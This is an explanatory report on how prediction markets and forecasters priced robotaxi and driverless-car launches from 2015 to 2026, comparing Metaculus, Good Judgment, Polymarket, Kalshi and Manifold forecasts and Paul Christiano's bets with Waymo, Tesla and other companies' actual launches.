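# Prediction markets and bets on robotaxi and driverless-car launches: how far they ran ahead of events

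## How a driverless-launch market works

In prediction markets on driverless cars, people bet on when a company will carry passengers in a car that nobody is supervising, a service known as a robotaxi. Most of the betting concerns Tesla, the electric-car maker, and Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Forecasters have estimated the odds since at least December 31, 2015, when zavaindar asked members of the forecasting site Metaculus for a probability in *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (2015). By April 2026, the exchange Polymarket alone had well over a hundred open markets on new forms of transport, most of them about Tesla, as Miller reported in *Automated Driving on Polymarket* (2026).

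The bets left a dated, numerical record that anyone can compare with the dates the cars actually drove. Reading it correctly requires some knowledge of how the contracts pay, and more of how their terms define "driverless".

### Contracts and prices

A contract is a tradable claim that pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. Someone who buys Yes at 29 cents will either gain 71 cents or lose 29. Every Yes share has a matching No share, and together they always pay $1, so a new market gets its first price when an offer for Yes and an offer for No add up to $1. In Polymarket's example, one trader offers 60 cents for Yes, another offers 40 cents for No, and the exchange uses the combined dollar to create one share for each.

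The price of a Yes share works as a probability because traders who think it is wrong can expect to profit by trading against it. If Yes costs 50 cents and a trader believes the true chance is 60%, the trader expects to make 10 cents on each share and buys, which pushes the price up. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* argues that either the market is, over the long run, at least as good as the best expert, or people can get rich by betting on whatever the expert says. The price is therefore called an implied probability, and 14 cents means about 14%.

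The argument holds only if someone who knows better is also able to bet. Miller thinks traders consistently expect Tesla to deliver sooner than it does, but Ontario law bars him from Polymarket, and he says he would stay out anyway to keep his analysis independent. The displayed price may also be one at which nobody can trade. If the best offer to buy is 34 cents and the best offer to sell is 40, Polymarket shows the midpoint, 37%. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, it shows the last trade, however old. Gaps are widest on long shots. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, a study of Polymarket's order book, found a quoted spread of 1,300 to 1,800 basis points (13% to 18%) on the tenth of contracts with the lowest probabilities. A price of 3 cents therefore indicates that an event is unlikely, but the difference between 3 and 5 cents means little.

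### Four platforms, four ways of settling

Polymarket and Kalshi both take real money, and they differ most in who decides what happened. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and the proposal stands unless someone disputes it within two hours. A dispute opens a second round of proposals. If someone disputes that round too, holders of the crypto token UMA vote on the outcome, and the whole process takes four to six days. Polymarket can publish clarifications during trading, but these may not change the question's basic intent.

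Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, decides the outcomes of its own contracts. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, its staff apply each contract's written terms to the sources they name, usually within hours of the close. Each winning contract pays $1, according to Kalshi's *Market Settlement*. CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), a register from the US derivatives regulator, lists a Kalshi contract from April 2024 on whether Tesla would release "the Robotaxi" to the public before a given date.

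Traders on Manifold bet with mana, a play currency that they cannot turn into cash, and every new user gets 1,000 mana free. According to Manifold's FAQ, the person who creates a market also resolves it and can use their own judgement, though moderators overturn decisions in exceptional cases. A Manifold price on a robotaxi launch is therefore partly a forecast of what the market's creator will count as a launch.

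Metaculus has no trading. Each member states a probability, and the site displays the median of those forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Members stake their score, a public record of past accuracy. Only administrators can resolve a question. Besides Yes or No, they can declare it Ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or Annulled if the facts are clear but the question is defective. Neither of those outcomes counts in anybody's score. A Metaculus member can forecast 2% without putting up any money, whereas a trader who wants to push a contract down to 2 cents has to lock up 98 cents a share until the deadline to earn 2 cents. This makes Metaculus forecasts and market prices hard to compare for very unlikely launches.

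### One ride at four levels

Engineers grade driving software from 0 to 5 on a scale that SAE, a standards body for the vehicle industry, first issued in 2014. Levels 0 and 1 cover ordinary cars with aids such as cruise control. The betting concerns levels 2 to 5, and an example shows how these differ. Suppose a car crossing a city at dusk comes upon a crash, where a police officer is waving traffic through on the wrong side of the road.

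At level 2 the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person behind the wheel is still driving. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout with the SAE chart, states that the driver must supervise constantly and steer or brake whenever safety requires it. The software may misread a traffic officer without warning, and the driver has to notice. Tesla sells supervised driving of this kind under the name Full Self-Driving (FSD).

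A level 3 car watches the road itself, so the person in the driver's seat can read a book but must take the wheel when the car signals. The car would signal at the crash scene. If nobody responded, it would stop, possibly in the middle of a freeway, as AGI Friday's spring 2025 newsletter post *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis* points out.

At level 4, no passenger has any driving duty, and the car may not have a steering wheel. It drives only within set limits, such as certain streets or weather, and must come to a safe stop on its own if it cannot interpret a police officer's signals. It may then send a query to a remote worker about whether to go through or turn round. A level 5 car can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions. No taxi business needs level 5, since a car that serves one city with nobody at the wheel is at level 4. A forecast about level 5 therefore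 concerns a far more distant event.

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases the level of automation on the role that the design assigns to the human, regardless of what the human actually does, so a driver who neglects the road is still the driver. A Tesla owner who crosses the whole city without touching the wheel has therefore taken a level 2 ride, and a video of that trip is not evidence that level 4 has arrived.

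### Where the supervisor sits

The SAE chart deals with the person in the driver's seat, but robotaxi companies have moved their staff out of that seat. A safety monitor is an employee who rides in any seat of the car to watch it and stop it if needed. When the monitor sits in the passenger seat, the driver's seat is empty and the car looks driverless from the pavement. In this report, a car is driverless only if no human, in the car or elsewhere, supervises it in real time, so a car with a safety monitor does not qualify.

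A driverless car can still receive remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who answer requests from the car, do not monitor it continuously, and give advice that the software can reject. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 of them on duty at a time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is too few to watch every car, which supports Waymo's description, but the ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies that question in 2026, and all seven declined to answer, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Wrong advice can still be dangerous. The same report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

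Some companies go further and let remote staff drive. Tesla told Markey's office that its operators can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, and Changing Lanes, Miller's newsletter, reports that the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide also use people who can drive the vehicles remotely. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) rules out remote driving for Aurora's trucks, which are to pull off the road safely if no assistant replies. Waymo departs slightly from its own slogan, since a US-based team can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). But a service is supervised only if someone watches the car continuously, ready to brake, so moving a stuck car out of a junction remotely doesn't make it supervised.

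A contract's title describes the question, but its written rules, called resolution criteria, determine which bets pay out. *Tesla launches unsupervised full self driving (FSD) by...?*, a Polymarket market that opened in December 2025, could resolve to Yes only if Tesla gave the feature a name indicating that it needs no human intervention, ran it on public roads without a supervising driver, and made it broadly available to the public. The conditions in *UFSD*, the terms of Kalshi's rival contract, look nearly the same.

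A Tesla with an empty driver's seat and an employee beside it, ready to press a stop button, does not count on Polymarket, whose rules disqualify any service in which a human, "on-site or remote", must supervise continuously or stay ready to intervene at any moment. It might count on Kalshi. The empty seat satisfies one of two alternative tests in Kalshi's terms, but the terms then exclude services that require a licensed driver to be present, watching or prepared to take control immediately, and someone with a stop button and no steering wheel may or may not be such a driver. Kalshi's terms do not mention remote supervisors, whereas Polymarket bars continuous remote supervision but expressly permits emergency-only oversight. The two platforms also use different evidence. Polymarket relies on a consensus of credible reporting, while Kalshi's list of sources includes Tesla and its chief executive,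 Elon Musk, alongside sixteen news organisations. Two contracts with almost identical titles can therefore trade at different prices even if traders agree about when the cars will come.

### Reading a deadline series

Exchanges often list several contracts on the same event with successive closing dates. In a copy of the Polymarket page from about 12 January 2026, the contract for Tesla launching unsupervised driving by 31 March stood at 29%, and the one for 30 June stood at 44%. The later contract should never cost less, since a launch by March is also a launch by June. If the June contract fell to 25 cents while March stayed at 29, a trader could buy June Yes for 25 cents and March No for 71, pay 96 cents for both, and collect at least $1 whatever happened.

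The gap between the two prices, 15 points, is the chance, as seen from January, that the launch would come in the second quarter. A more useful figure is the chance of a second-quarter launch if the first quarter passed without one. Only 71% of the possibilities remain in that case, so the calculation is

(0.44 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) = 0.15 / 0.71 ≈ 0.21

or about 21%. The price on 1 April could well have been different, because traders would by then have known why the launch had not come. It also helps to compare the two periods by length. Spread evenly, the January prices work out at a chance of about 0.44% a day up to the end of March and 0.26% a day in the three months after it. Traders were treating the launch as something close at hand, although the same prices made it more likely than not (56%) that June would end without one.

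### Scoring a forecast

If a price of 29 cents is exactly right, the contract should resolve No 71% of the time, and even an 80% forecast should miss one time in five. One missed launch is therefore very weak evidence about whether forecasters are too hopeful. Several misses in a series of deadlines for the same launch are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a single delay can make the March, June and December contracts all resolve No. Misses on unrelated launches are stronger evidence. If ten such launches were each correctly priced at 30%, the chance that none would happen is under 3%.

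Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted. About three in ten events given a 30% chance should happen; if only one in ten consistently does, the forecasts are too high. The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 29% forecast for a launch scores 0.29², or 0.084, if the launch doesn't happen, and 0.71², or 0.504, if it does. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus reports that its community averaged 0.108 on questions on all subjects that resolved in 2021.

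Any such score depends heavily on the horizon, the time between when a forecast is read and its deadline. On 12 January 2026, the March contract had a horizon of 78 days and the June contract 169. A day before the deadline, nearly everyone knows the answer and the price is close to 0 or 100. That last price is often the one still displayed after a market closes, and scoring it makes the crowd look very accurate. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum using data from March 2023, reports a community Brier score of 0.126 over the whole time questions were open, but a better score of 0.092 under the site's default setting, which uses the forecast at resolution. One remedy is to choose the scoring time in advance. Metaculus' "spot" scores, described in its *Scores FAQ*, do this by counting only the forecast standing at a specified time.

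The forecast shown on a resolved question's page can date from long before the resolution. The page for zavaindar's question shows 35% from 198 forecasters and a resolution of No in January 2018. Forecasting closed on 1 March 2016, so the 35% was 22 months old when 2018 began.

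## Forecasts and private bets from 2015 to 2023

### Company dates and the first crowd odds

Around 2015, the companies developing self-driving cars expected to have them ready within a few years. In January 2015, Google expected driverless cars on public roads in two to five years, according to Claims Journal's *Google Expects Driverless Cars on Public Roads in 2 to 5 Years* (2015). But Chris Urmson, who led the project that became Waymo, said Google did not yet know how it would make money on them. In December, Elon Musk promised "complete autonomy in approximately two years" at Tesla, plus a year or more for regulators to approve it. Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, noted that Musk's estimate 15 months earlier had been five or six years, and that Google hoped to commercialise its technology by 2020.

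In 2016 large carmakers began to name 2021 as the year for fully autonomous cars. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* pointed out that self-driving cars had repeatedly been described as five years away. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had said five years in 2012, Musk had said something similar in 2014, and Google had said it again in 2015. The magazine still found the new date somewhat credible, because carmakers know how to mass-produce a car and have the most to lose if it goes wrong.

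None of these dates came with a probability, but Metaculus members supplied some. The question *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?*, written by zavaindar, opened ten days after Musk's interview appeared and covered almost exactly his two years. Its results show a median forecast of 35%, with the middle half of forecasts between 22% and 51%, so about one forecaster in four thought such cars more likely than not. If the answer is No, a forecast of 35% earns a Brier score of 0.12.

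The wording left unclear what "fully autonomous" required. Two months before the question opened, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin in a Google car called Firefly. Waymo (2020) describes the trip as the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads. Forecasters must have had more than a single ride in mind.

They were much more hopeful about taxis. Metaculus' *Will a Self-Driving Car be available for ride service* (2016) had a deadline at the end of 2018, and its 336 forecasters reached a median of 66%, with the middle half between 53% and 76%. It resolved No, giving the median forecast a Brier score of 0.44. Forecasting on both questions closed about 22 months before the deadline, so the horizon doesn't explain the gap between 35% and 66%. A taxi service is an easier target than a car that can drive anywhere, and forecasters had also read another year of company announcements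 by the time forecasting on the taxi question closed in February 2017.

The crowd's forecast of 66% was too high, but the crowd was right about the kind of event to expect. Waymo launched a ride service, Waymo One, on 5 December 2018, less than four weeks before the deadline (Waymo, 2018). It did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 8 October 2020, in Phoenix, 21 months after the deadline.

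Metaculus was small, with about 1,300 registered participants in mid-2016, but its members seem to have been fairly careful forecasters in general. Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind* reported a review of more than 2,000 predictions on all subjects, in which events that users had rated 80% likely happened about 80% of the time.

### What the Good Judgment crowd expected

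Good Judgment Inc., which builds on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, runs a public site where volunteers give probabilities and compete on accuracy. Kapoor and MacDuffie (2017), in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, described a contest on vehicles that they organised there in 2016. It drew 1,530 forecasters and had 13 questions, nine on electric cars and four on autonomous ones. A second contest, from July 2017 to August 2018, had eight more questions on autonomous vehicles, and Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde (2018) analysed it in a report with the same title. The table gives the four autonomous-vehicle questions from 2016 and three from the second contest.

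| Event | Crowd at first | Crowd later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US state enacts a law allowing autonomous vehicles on its roads, 12 August to end of 2016 | Unlikely | Probable | Yes, 29 September 2016 |
| Tesla's Autopilot gains the ability to take highway off-ramps | Probably not before 2017 | Before November 2016 | 21 September 2016 |
| Google announces public testing of fully autonomous cars in a US city before 2017 | 30–50% | Steady decline | No |
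| An Uber self-driving car has an accident with a public passenger aboard, 14 October 2016 to 1 January 2017 | Unlikely | Less likely still | No |
| The US president signs a law allowing more exemptions for autonomous vehicles before 2018 | About 30% | Near 0% | No |
| General Motors tests an autonomous vehicle in New York City before April 2018 | 70% | Near 0% | No |
| Waymo launches a driverless service open to the public before July 2018 | 75% | 15% | Yes, 13 March 2018 |

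In 2016 the crowd's initial probabilities were too low on two of the four questions. Most forecasters expected some state to pass a law eventually but doubted that it would happen in time, until California's legislature sent a bill to the governor at the end of August. They also thought the off-ramp feature was too difficult for that year, particularly with federal investigators looking into Tesla crashes, but changed their minds after Musk announced on 11 September that it was a week or two away. The feature was only a form of supervised driving, so we can learn little from it about driverless cars. The crowd was right to become doubtful about Google, but only narrowly, since the company announced a public programme in Phoenix on 25 April 2017, less than four months after the deadline.

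The electric-car questions help test whether these forecasters simply liked new technology. Their forecast that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 cars in 2016 peaked at 85%, and Tesla narrowly missed that mark. But their final forecast gave China a 7% chance of selling 500,000 electric vehicles that year, and it sold 507,000. Three weeks before the start-up Atieva, by then called Lucid Motors, began taking orders, they gave a 1% chance that it or either of two rivals would do so by the end of the year.

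By the second contest, early forecasts on autonomous vehicles leaned optimistic on six of the eight questions, by Kapoor and colleagues' count. The clearest example is the forecast that General Motors would test cars in New York. The company had announced the tests, and tests with a backup driver would have counted, yet the forecast fell from 70% to about 35% in the first half of January 2018 and then to zero. Forecasters mentioned the company's workload in California and the New York winter. Then, on 18 March, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona.

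### Waymo's launch at 15%

On the Waymo question, by contrast, the crowd ended up too pessimistic. In November 2017 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said the company was working on a commercial driverless service that the public would use to commute or to get home from a night out (Fortune, 2017). The Good Judgment question opened ten days later, and the crowd settled at about 75%. The forecast dropped to 40% in early December, recovered to 50% by the end of the year, and fell to 15% in the new year. It was still 15% when the question resolved Yes, giving a Brier score of 0.72.

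The rules explain part of this. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 July 2018, will Waymo launch a driverless transportation service* (2017) allowed a service limited to Waymo's early riders, people it had invited to try its cars. It also allowed a safety operator aboard, as long as the operator stayed out of the driver's seat. On 4 December 2017 the site clarified that the early rider programme as it then stood was not enough. The question was settled in March 2018 because early riders could now hail a minivan with nobody in the driver's seat, though Fortune (2018) called the driverless programme small.

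A forecaster who took "open to the public" in its ordinary sense would have been right to doubt a launch by July 2018, since that didn't happen until October 2020. The 15% forecast was therefore reasonable under the title, but it was too low under the written rules. It also didn't reflect what many individuals believed. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost everyone had put more than 80% on either Yes or No, with more of them on No.

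The site later posed a stricter question about Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. Services with backup drivers or fixed routes did not count. The 161 forecasters' final estimate was a 0% chance of a commercial launch before 2021, according to Good Judgment Open, and Cruise had not launched by then.

### Paul Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, bet over a much longer horizon. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because everyone disagreed with him, and he lost them. He published a post-mortem, *Self driving car bets* (Christiano, 2023), in the month they came due.

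In April 2016 Christiano put the chance at 60%. If that was right, a bet at even odds would gain 20 cents on average for each dollar staked (0.60 − 0.40), a thin margin for a bet that takes seven years to pay. He says he bet to put his position on record rather than to make a profit. He also wanted to make as many bets as he could, to test his general belief that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from what a technology can't yet do. His estimate fell to 50–60% by mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018, so for about five years he held bets he would no longer have offered on the same terms.

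The result was not close. Christiano thinks the first deployment that might have met the bar was Phoenix in 2022. Some of the bets had a stricter condition, that the service cover more than half of the commutes within a city, after allowing for bad weather and for trips that start or end outside the service area. He thought Phoenix still failed that condition. One reader listed the cities where Cruise was operating or planning to operate, and even that generous list had only eight. Another reader objected that San Francisco might not count either, because new riders faced a waitlist and Cruise offered many of its users only half the city, between 10 pm and 5 am.

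Looking back, Christiano thinks he should have said 30–40% on the evidence he had in 2016. He had picked up only 10 to 20 hours' worth of information about the field and had spent an hour or two on the forecast itself. He now gives more weight to the facts that ten cities is a lot, that things tend to take longer than expected, and that experts know of practical barriers that they find hard to spell out. If the true chance was 30–40%, his even-odds bets would lose an average of 20 to 40 cents per dollar bet.

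He argues that a forecast of 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, so he doesn't accept that the sceptics were simply right. In his view, the technology and regulations had matured enough by 2023 to make deployment possible, and the date of the tenth city depended on chance events such as the pandemic, which badly set back ride-hailing.

The bets are too weak as evidence to settle whether the true chance was 10% or 35%. They all depended on roughly the same event, so a dozen losses carry little more information than one. A No was about 1.4 times as likely if the true chance was 10% as if it was 35% (0.90/0.65), so the result should move someone who started out undecided only slightly towards 10%.

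### Was the period wildly optimistic?

Christiano's post is partly a protest against the common use of self-driving cars as an example of AI hype. He writes that "wild overoptimism" does not match his experience. Almost everyone he talked to thought that 50% was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He thinks the impression of hype comes from high company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. He considers valuations weak evidence because even a modest chance of success could justify them. If a working robotaxi business would be worth $100 billion, a 20% chance of building one is worth about $20 billion, and investors who pay that much may well expect the business to fail.

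His account is first-hand, but his sample was small and probably lopsided. It came from his own circle in technology and academia, and he could only bet against people who disagreed with him. Metaculus had a different crowd, which gave a 66% chance to a self-driving ride service by the end of 2018. Anyone who believed that in early 2017 had little reason to call the idea of ten cities by mid-2023 crazy. Metaculus members were also hopeful about private cars. The last estimate on *In what year will half of new cars sold in the US* (Anthony, 2017), before forecasting closed in January 2020, was that fully autonomous cars would make up half of new US sales by December 2031.

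The company forecasts, or at least Google's, were more accurate than they look. Google's range of two to five years from January 2015 ended in January 2020. Driverless cars reached public roads within that range. By November 2017 Waymo had taken its employees out of part of its test fleet and was sending dozens of empty minivans around greater Phoenix. The hope of a commercial product by 2020 also came roughly true when Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public in October of that year. Musk's two years ended in December 2017 without the complete autonomy he had described.

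Google's dates could mislead readers about scale. A reader of the 2015 headline might reasonably have pictured driverless cars in most large cities by 2020, though the headline did not claim this. Christiano's bets did specify a scale of ten cities, which was reached about three years late. In a comment almost three years after his post, he counted 11 US cities on Waymo's website and noted that a few of them probably still had waitlists.

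Volunteer forecasters and executives were more optimistic in this period than the engineers and academics Christiano met. His own 60% estimate was also optimistic, though not wildly so, since he had lowered it below 50% within two years.

### Levels 3, 4 and 5

The best evidence of forecasters being too pessimistic comes from a group of questions that Metaculus opened in March 2020, on when cars at each of the upper SAE levels would be developed and commercially available. For level 3, the median forecast in *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* was 30 October 2022, and the middle half of the distribution ran from August 2021 to August 2025. The question resolved to 15 April 2021, 18 months before the median and four months before the date by which forecasters had given level 3 a 25% chance of arriving.

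Metaculus dates Level 4 to 20 October 2020, twelve days after Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to everyone. The question had opened only seven months earlier, and forecasters could choose any date up to 2119. Most of the 32 forecasters had probably expected a later date.

Level 4 thus arrived before level 3, since the levels don't have to arrive in order. Waymo could reach level 4 by confining its cars to one well-mapped suburb and selling rides, whereas a carmaker that sells a level 3 car has to hand control back safely to a customer who has stopped watching the road. Audi's attempt shows that level 3 was not easy either. Forecasters in the second Good Judgment contest were asked whether Audi would sell or lease a car with its Traffic Jam Pilot by 20 July 2018, and it did not.

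The level 5 question is still open. In January 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was 28 November 2029, with the middle half of the distribution between September 2026 and May 2036. By late 2025 the list beside zavaindar's question showed a median of 4 August 2029, almost four months earlier, although forecasts of this kind often move later as time passes. The median still implies that level 5 is slightly more likely than not before 2030, which is striking because the crowd had been too hopeful about a single taxi service in 2016.

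In codinghorror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, programmer Jeff Atwood announced a $10,000 bet with fellow programmer John Carmack on whether level 5 cars will be commercially available for passenger use in major cities by 1 January 2030. Carmack bet that they will be, and Atwood bet against it. The loser pays the money to a charity of the winner's choice.

### Who had changed their minds by 2023

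The Metaculus crowd had become much more cautious about particular launches. In *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability* (tdevassal, 2021), 122 forecasters gave Tesla a 1% chance of doing so before the end of 2021, and the question resolved No. Forecasting closed on 31 October, so the 1% covered only the last two months of the year, but it was correct, whereas Tesla's chief executive had expected complete autonomy four years earlier.

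Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series*, opened a question on whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by 27 May 2024. The last forecast was again 1%, and the question stayed open until the deadline. It resolved No. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, opened its service in the city to the public in September 2025, about 16 months after the deadline.

Metaculus' baseline score, averaged over the time a question is open, gives a fairer measure of how far opinion had moved. A yes-or-no forecast earns 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability it gave to what happened, so a constant 50% earns 0. On the 2016 ride-service question the crowd scored −14.8, the same as a constant forecast of about 55% for Yes. In December 2022 forecasting began on Metaculus' *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take* (2022), about a self-driving taxi from Oakland to San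 Francisco at rush hour. The crowd ended at 1%, but its score of 82.2 over the year matches a constant forecast of about 12%. A trip across the Bay Bridge at rush hour is a harder test, so only part of the fall from 55% to 12% reflects a change in opinion.

The Good Judgment crowd had corrected much faster and gone too far, lowering its forecast on Waymo from 75% to 15% within two months, shortly before the launch. In hindsight, Christiano cut his figure for 2016 by 20 to 30 points, but he stayed fairly hopeful. In July 2023 he expected ten of the 50 largest US cities to have a service within about two and a half years.

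The people who bet against Christiano had no loss to make them reconsider their forecasts. Those forecasts may still have been too pessimistic, since Christiano also wrote in his later comment that self-driving cars had by then spread faster than most technical people expected in 2016.

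## Forecasts of expansion to more cities

By 2023 Waymo was selling rides in Phoenix in unsupervised cars, and forecasters turned to how quickly the service would spread. These forecasts were mostly more accurate than the early ones, and some were too low. That improvement would be expected if the early forecasts were too hopeful only because people underrated the technology's difficulty, since Waymo had already overcome it. The forecasts that still look too hopeful mainly concern the number of rides and cars.

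### Waymo's openings, 2020 to 2026

Waymo took almost five years to open in its first five metropolitan areas and then added ten more between January and September 2026. The dates below mark the start of public service, which often meant inviting people from a waiting list.

| Date | New areas | Total |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Phoenix | 1 |
| August 2023 | San Francisco | 2 |
| 2024 | Los Angeles | 3 |
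| 2025 | Austin, Atlanta | 5 |
| January 2026 | Miami | 6 |
| February 2026 | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | 10 |
| By July 2026 | Nashville | 11 |
| 1 September 2026 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa | 14 |
| 14 September 2026 | Las Vegas | 15 |

According to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), the total was still 15 on 30 October, and Waymo listed another 15 US cities as coming next. Sources can differ slightly on the count. After the three openings of 1 September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gave the total as 14 cities, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gave it as 13 metropolitan areas.

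Many cities also have two opening dates, one for the first riders and one for everyone, so a forecast can be right about one and wrong about the other. In Dallas, Waymo began in February with people on an interest list and opened to anyone with the app on 4 August, by which time nearly 150,000 people from the list had ridden, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Houston followed on 20 August, according to Waymo's list of openings. Waymo announced that San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone on 14 October, about eight months after the first public rides in San Antonio but only six weeks after those in San Diego.

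Ridership grew even faster than the number of cities. Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that weekly rides passed 250,000 in April 2025 and reached 500,000 in March 2026.

No other American company came close. Cruise launched a commercial service in San Francisco in 2022 but withdrew its cars after its handling of an accident in autumn 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise resumed supervised driving in some cities in May 2024. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024. Zoox was still carrying only employees in August 2024 and opened to the public in Las Vegas on 10 September 2025.

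In August 2022, Chongqing and Wuhan became the first cities in China with pilot rules for fully driverless commercial cars, and Baidu's Apollo Go has since spread to other large cities. WeRide has put autonomous vehicles in more than 60 cities across 13 countries. That figure isn't comparable with Waymo's 15 cities, because it covers more than driverless taxis and WeRide holds driverless permits in only nine countries.

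### Christiano's two and a half years

Paul Christiano made one of the most accurate forecasts of this expansion in July 2023, the same month he lost his bets on ten cities by that date. He told a reader who asked about the next five years that his median was 2.5 years, or January 2026, until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities.

In January 2026 Waymo served six metropolitan areas, and Zoox was running in Las Vegas. San Jose and Mesa, which are also among the 50 largest cities, lay partly within Waymo's Bay Area and Phoenix service areas, so a generous count gives nine cities. Service in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio opened in February, which brought the total to 12, or to ten without San Jose and Mesa. Orlando is too small to be among the 50. Either way, the tenth city came about a month after Christiano's median.

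The result is less impressive if a city counts only once anyone can ride without an invitation. By that standard, the tenth city qualified between August and mid-October 2026, depending on whether San Jose and Mesa count, so Christiano was seven to nine months too early. His wording, "a member of the public", fits either standard, because it describes both a rider invited from an interest list and somebody still waiting for an invitation, who can't hail a car.

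He was also lucky in the exact figure. He first wrote two years, changed it within a minute of posting, and told readers to judge the stability of his forecasts by that change. He said he knew nothing about the field beyond public announcements. He made the forecast a few months before Cruise, then the second-largest operator, took its cars off the streets, a loss that Waymo's faster growth later made up for.

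Still, he did not overcorrect after losing his bets. He said he would take the original bet again at even odds with a deadline of July 2028, and he would have won it about two years before that deadline. His median forecast for the stricter version, in which the service must cover more than half of a city's commutes, was 3.5 years, or January 2027, which has not yet come.

### Ten cities anywhere in the world

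A much larger group of forecasters traded on a similar question with an earlier deadline of 1 January 2025, Manifold's *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi*. A copy of the page from 30 November 2024 shows 411 traders and a price of 73%.

With a month to go, traders had little left to learn about the cars, since Waymo's next two cities, Austin and Atlanta, were not due until early 2025. Traders disagreed about which existing services met the rules. Each city had to have more than 300,000 inhabitants and a service that anyone could register for, with "no test, backup or remote human driver". The service could have limited supply but could not be a restricted experiment.

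Waymo could contribute at most four cities (Phoenix, Mesa, San Francisco and Los Angeles), so a Yes required at least six in China. One trader named six (Wuhan, Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chongqing and Guangzhou) and thought there were at least four others if Apollo Go's website was right.

Another trader replied that the Chinese services relied heavily on remote humans, so none of them counted. Supporters of Yes answered that staff who monitor or advise a car are not driving it. This is a good argument for Waymo, whose remote staff normally only advise. Its cars in California stopped for remote help about four times per 100 rides in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The argument is weaker for Apollo Go, whose staff can drive its cars remotely.

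In Wuhan, according to a second-hand account from a visitor, some robotaxis still had drivers, and the driverless ones covered only about a quarter of the service area. The market's creator called this a tough case. He thought a good chance of getting a human driver would rule a city out, but he also said he mainly cared whether robotaxis were in wide use outside experiments.

Traders on both sides sold their shares because they could not tell how the rules would apply. Someone also urged the creator to leave the market so that he could decide without bias.

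The strict wording favoured No, since it excluded remote drivers and most of the cities would have to be in China, but the creator's stated aim favoured Yes. The 73% was therefore largely a forecast of how he would interpret his own rules. However he ruled, it is poor evidence about whether traders were too hopeful about the technology.

### Waymo's map at the end of 2025

Markets about Waymo alone had clearer rules. Traders on Manifold's *How many US metro areas will Waymo serve* bet on how many areas would have paid, driverless rides for the general public at the end of 2025. Areas with waiting lists counted. The market resolved to the 6–7 band. Copies of the page show how the prices changed during the first half of the year.

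| Metro areas | 31 January | 28 April | 24 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 4% | 2% | 1.9% |
| 4–5 | 45% | 17% | 14% |
| 6–7 (outcome) | 30% | 56% | 64% |
| 8–9 | 10% | 19% | 16% |
| 10 or more | 11% | 5% | 5% |

In January, when the page was still called *How many cities will Waymo serve at the end of 2025?*, the traders' favourite answer was too low. But the average forecast implied by all their prices was 6.1 areas, very close to the actual number, six. This average uses the midpoint of each band, except for the lowest and highest, which are counted as 3 and 10.5.

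The count reached six only because San Jose is officially a separate metropolitan area from San Francisco. Waymo reached San Jose by extending its Bay Area service, and if the two had counted as one area, the 4–5 band would have won. The person who ran the market misread it for a while and bought 4–5 after Waymo was already serving six areas. With only 16 traders, one such mistake could noticeably move the price.

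Manifold's *Which new cities will Waymo serve at the end of 2025?* treated the same expansion differently. It voided San Jose and four of its neighbours, resolved Austin and Atlanta to Yes, and resolved 13 other cities to No, including Miami, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, which all opened in the first two months of 2026. One trader bought Yes in November 2025 after Waymo announced driverless operation in new cities, but those cars were not yet carrying the public. Waymo had said in December 2024 that it would work towards opening in Miami in 2026, and it opened there in January 2026.

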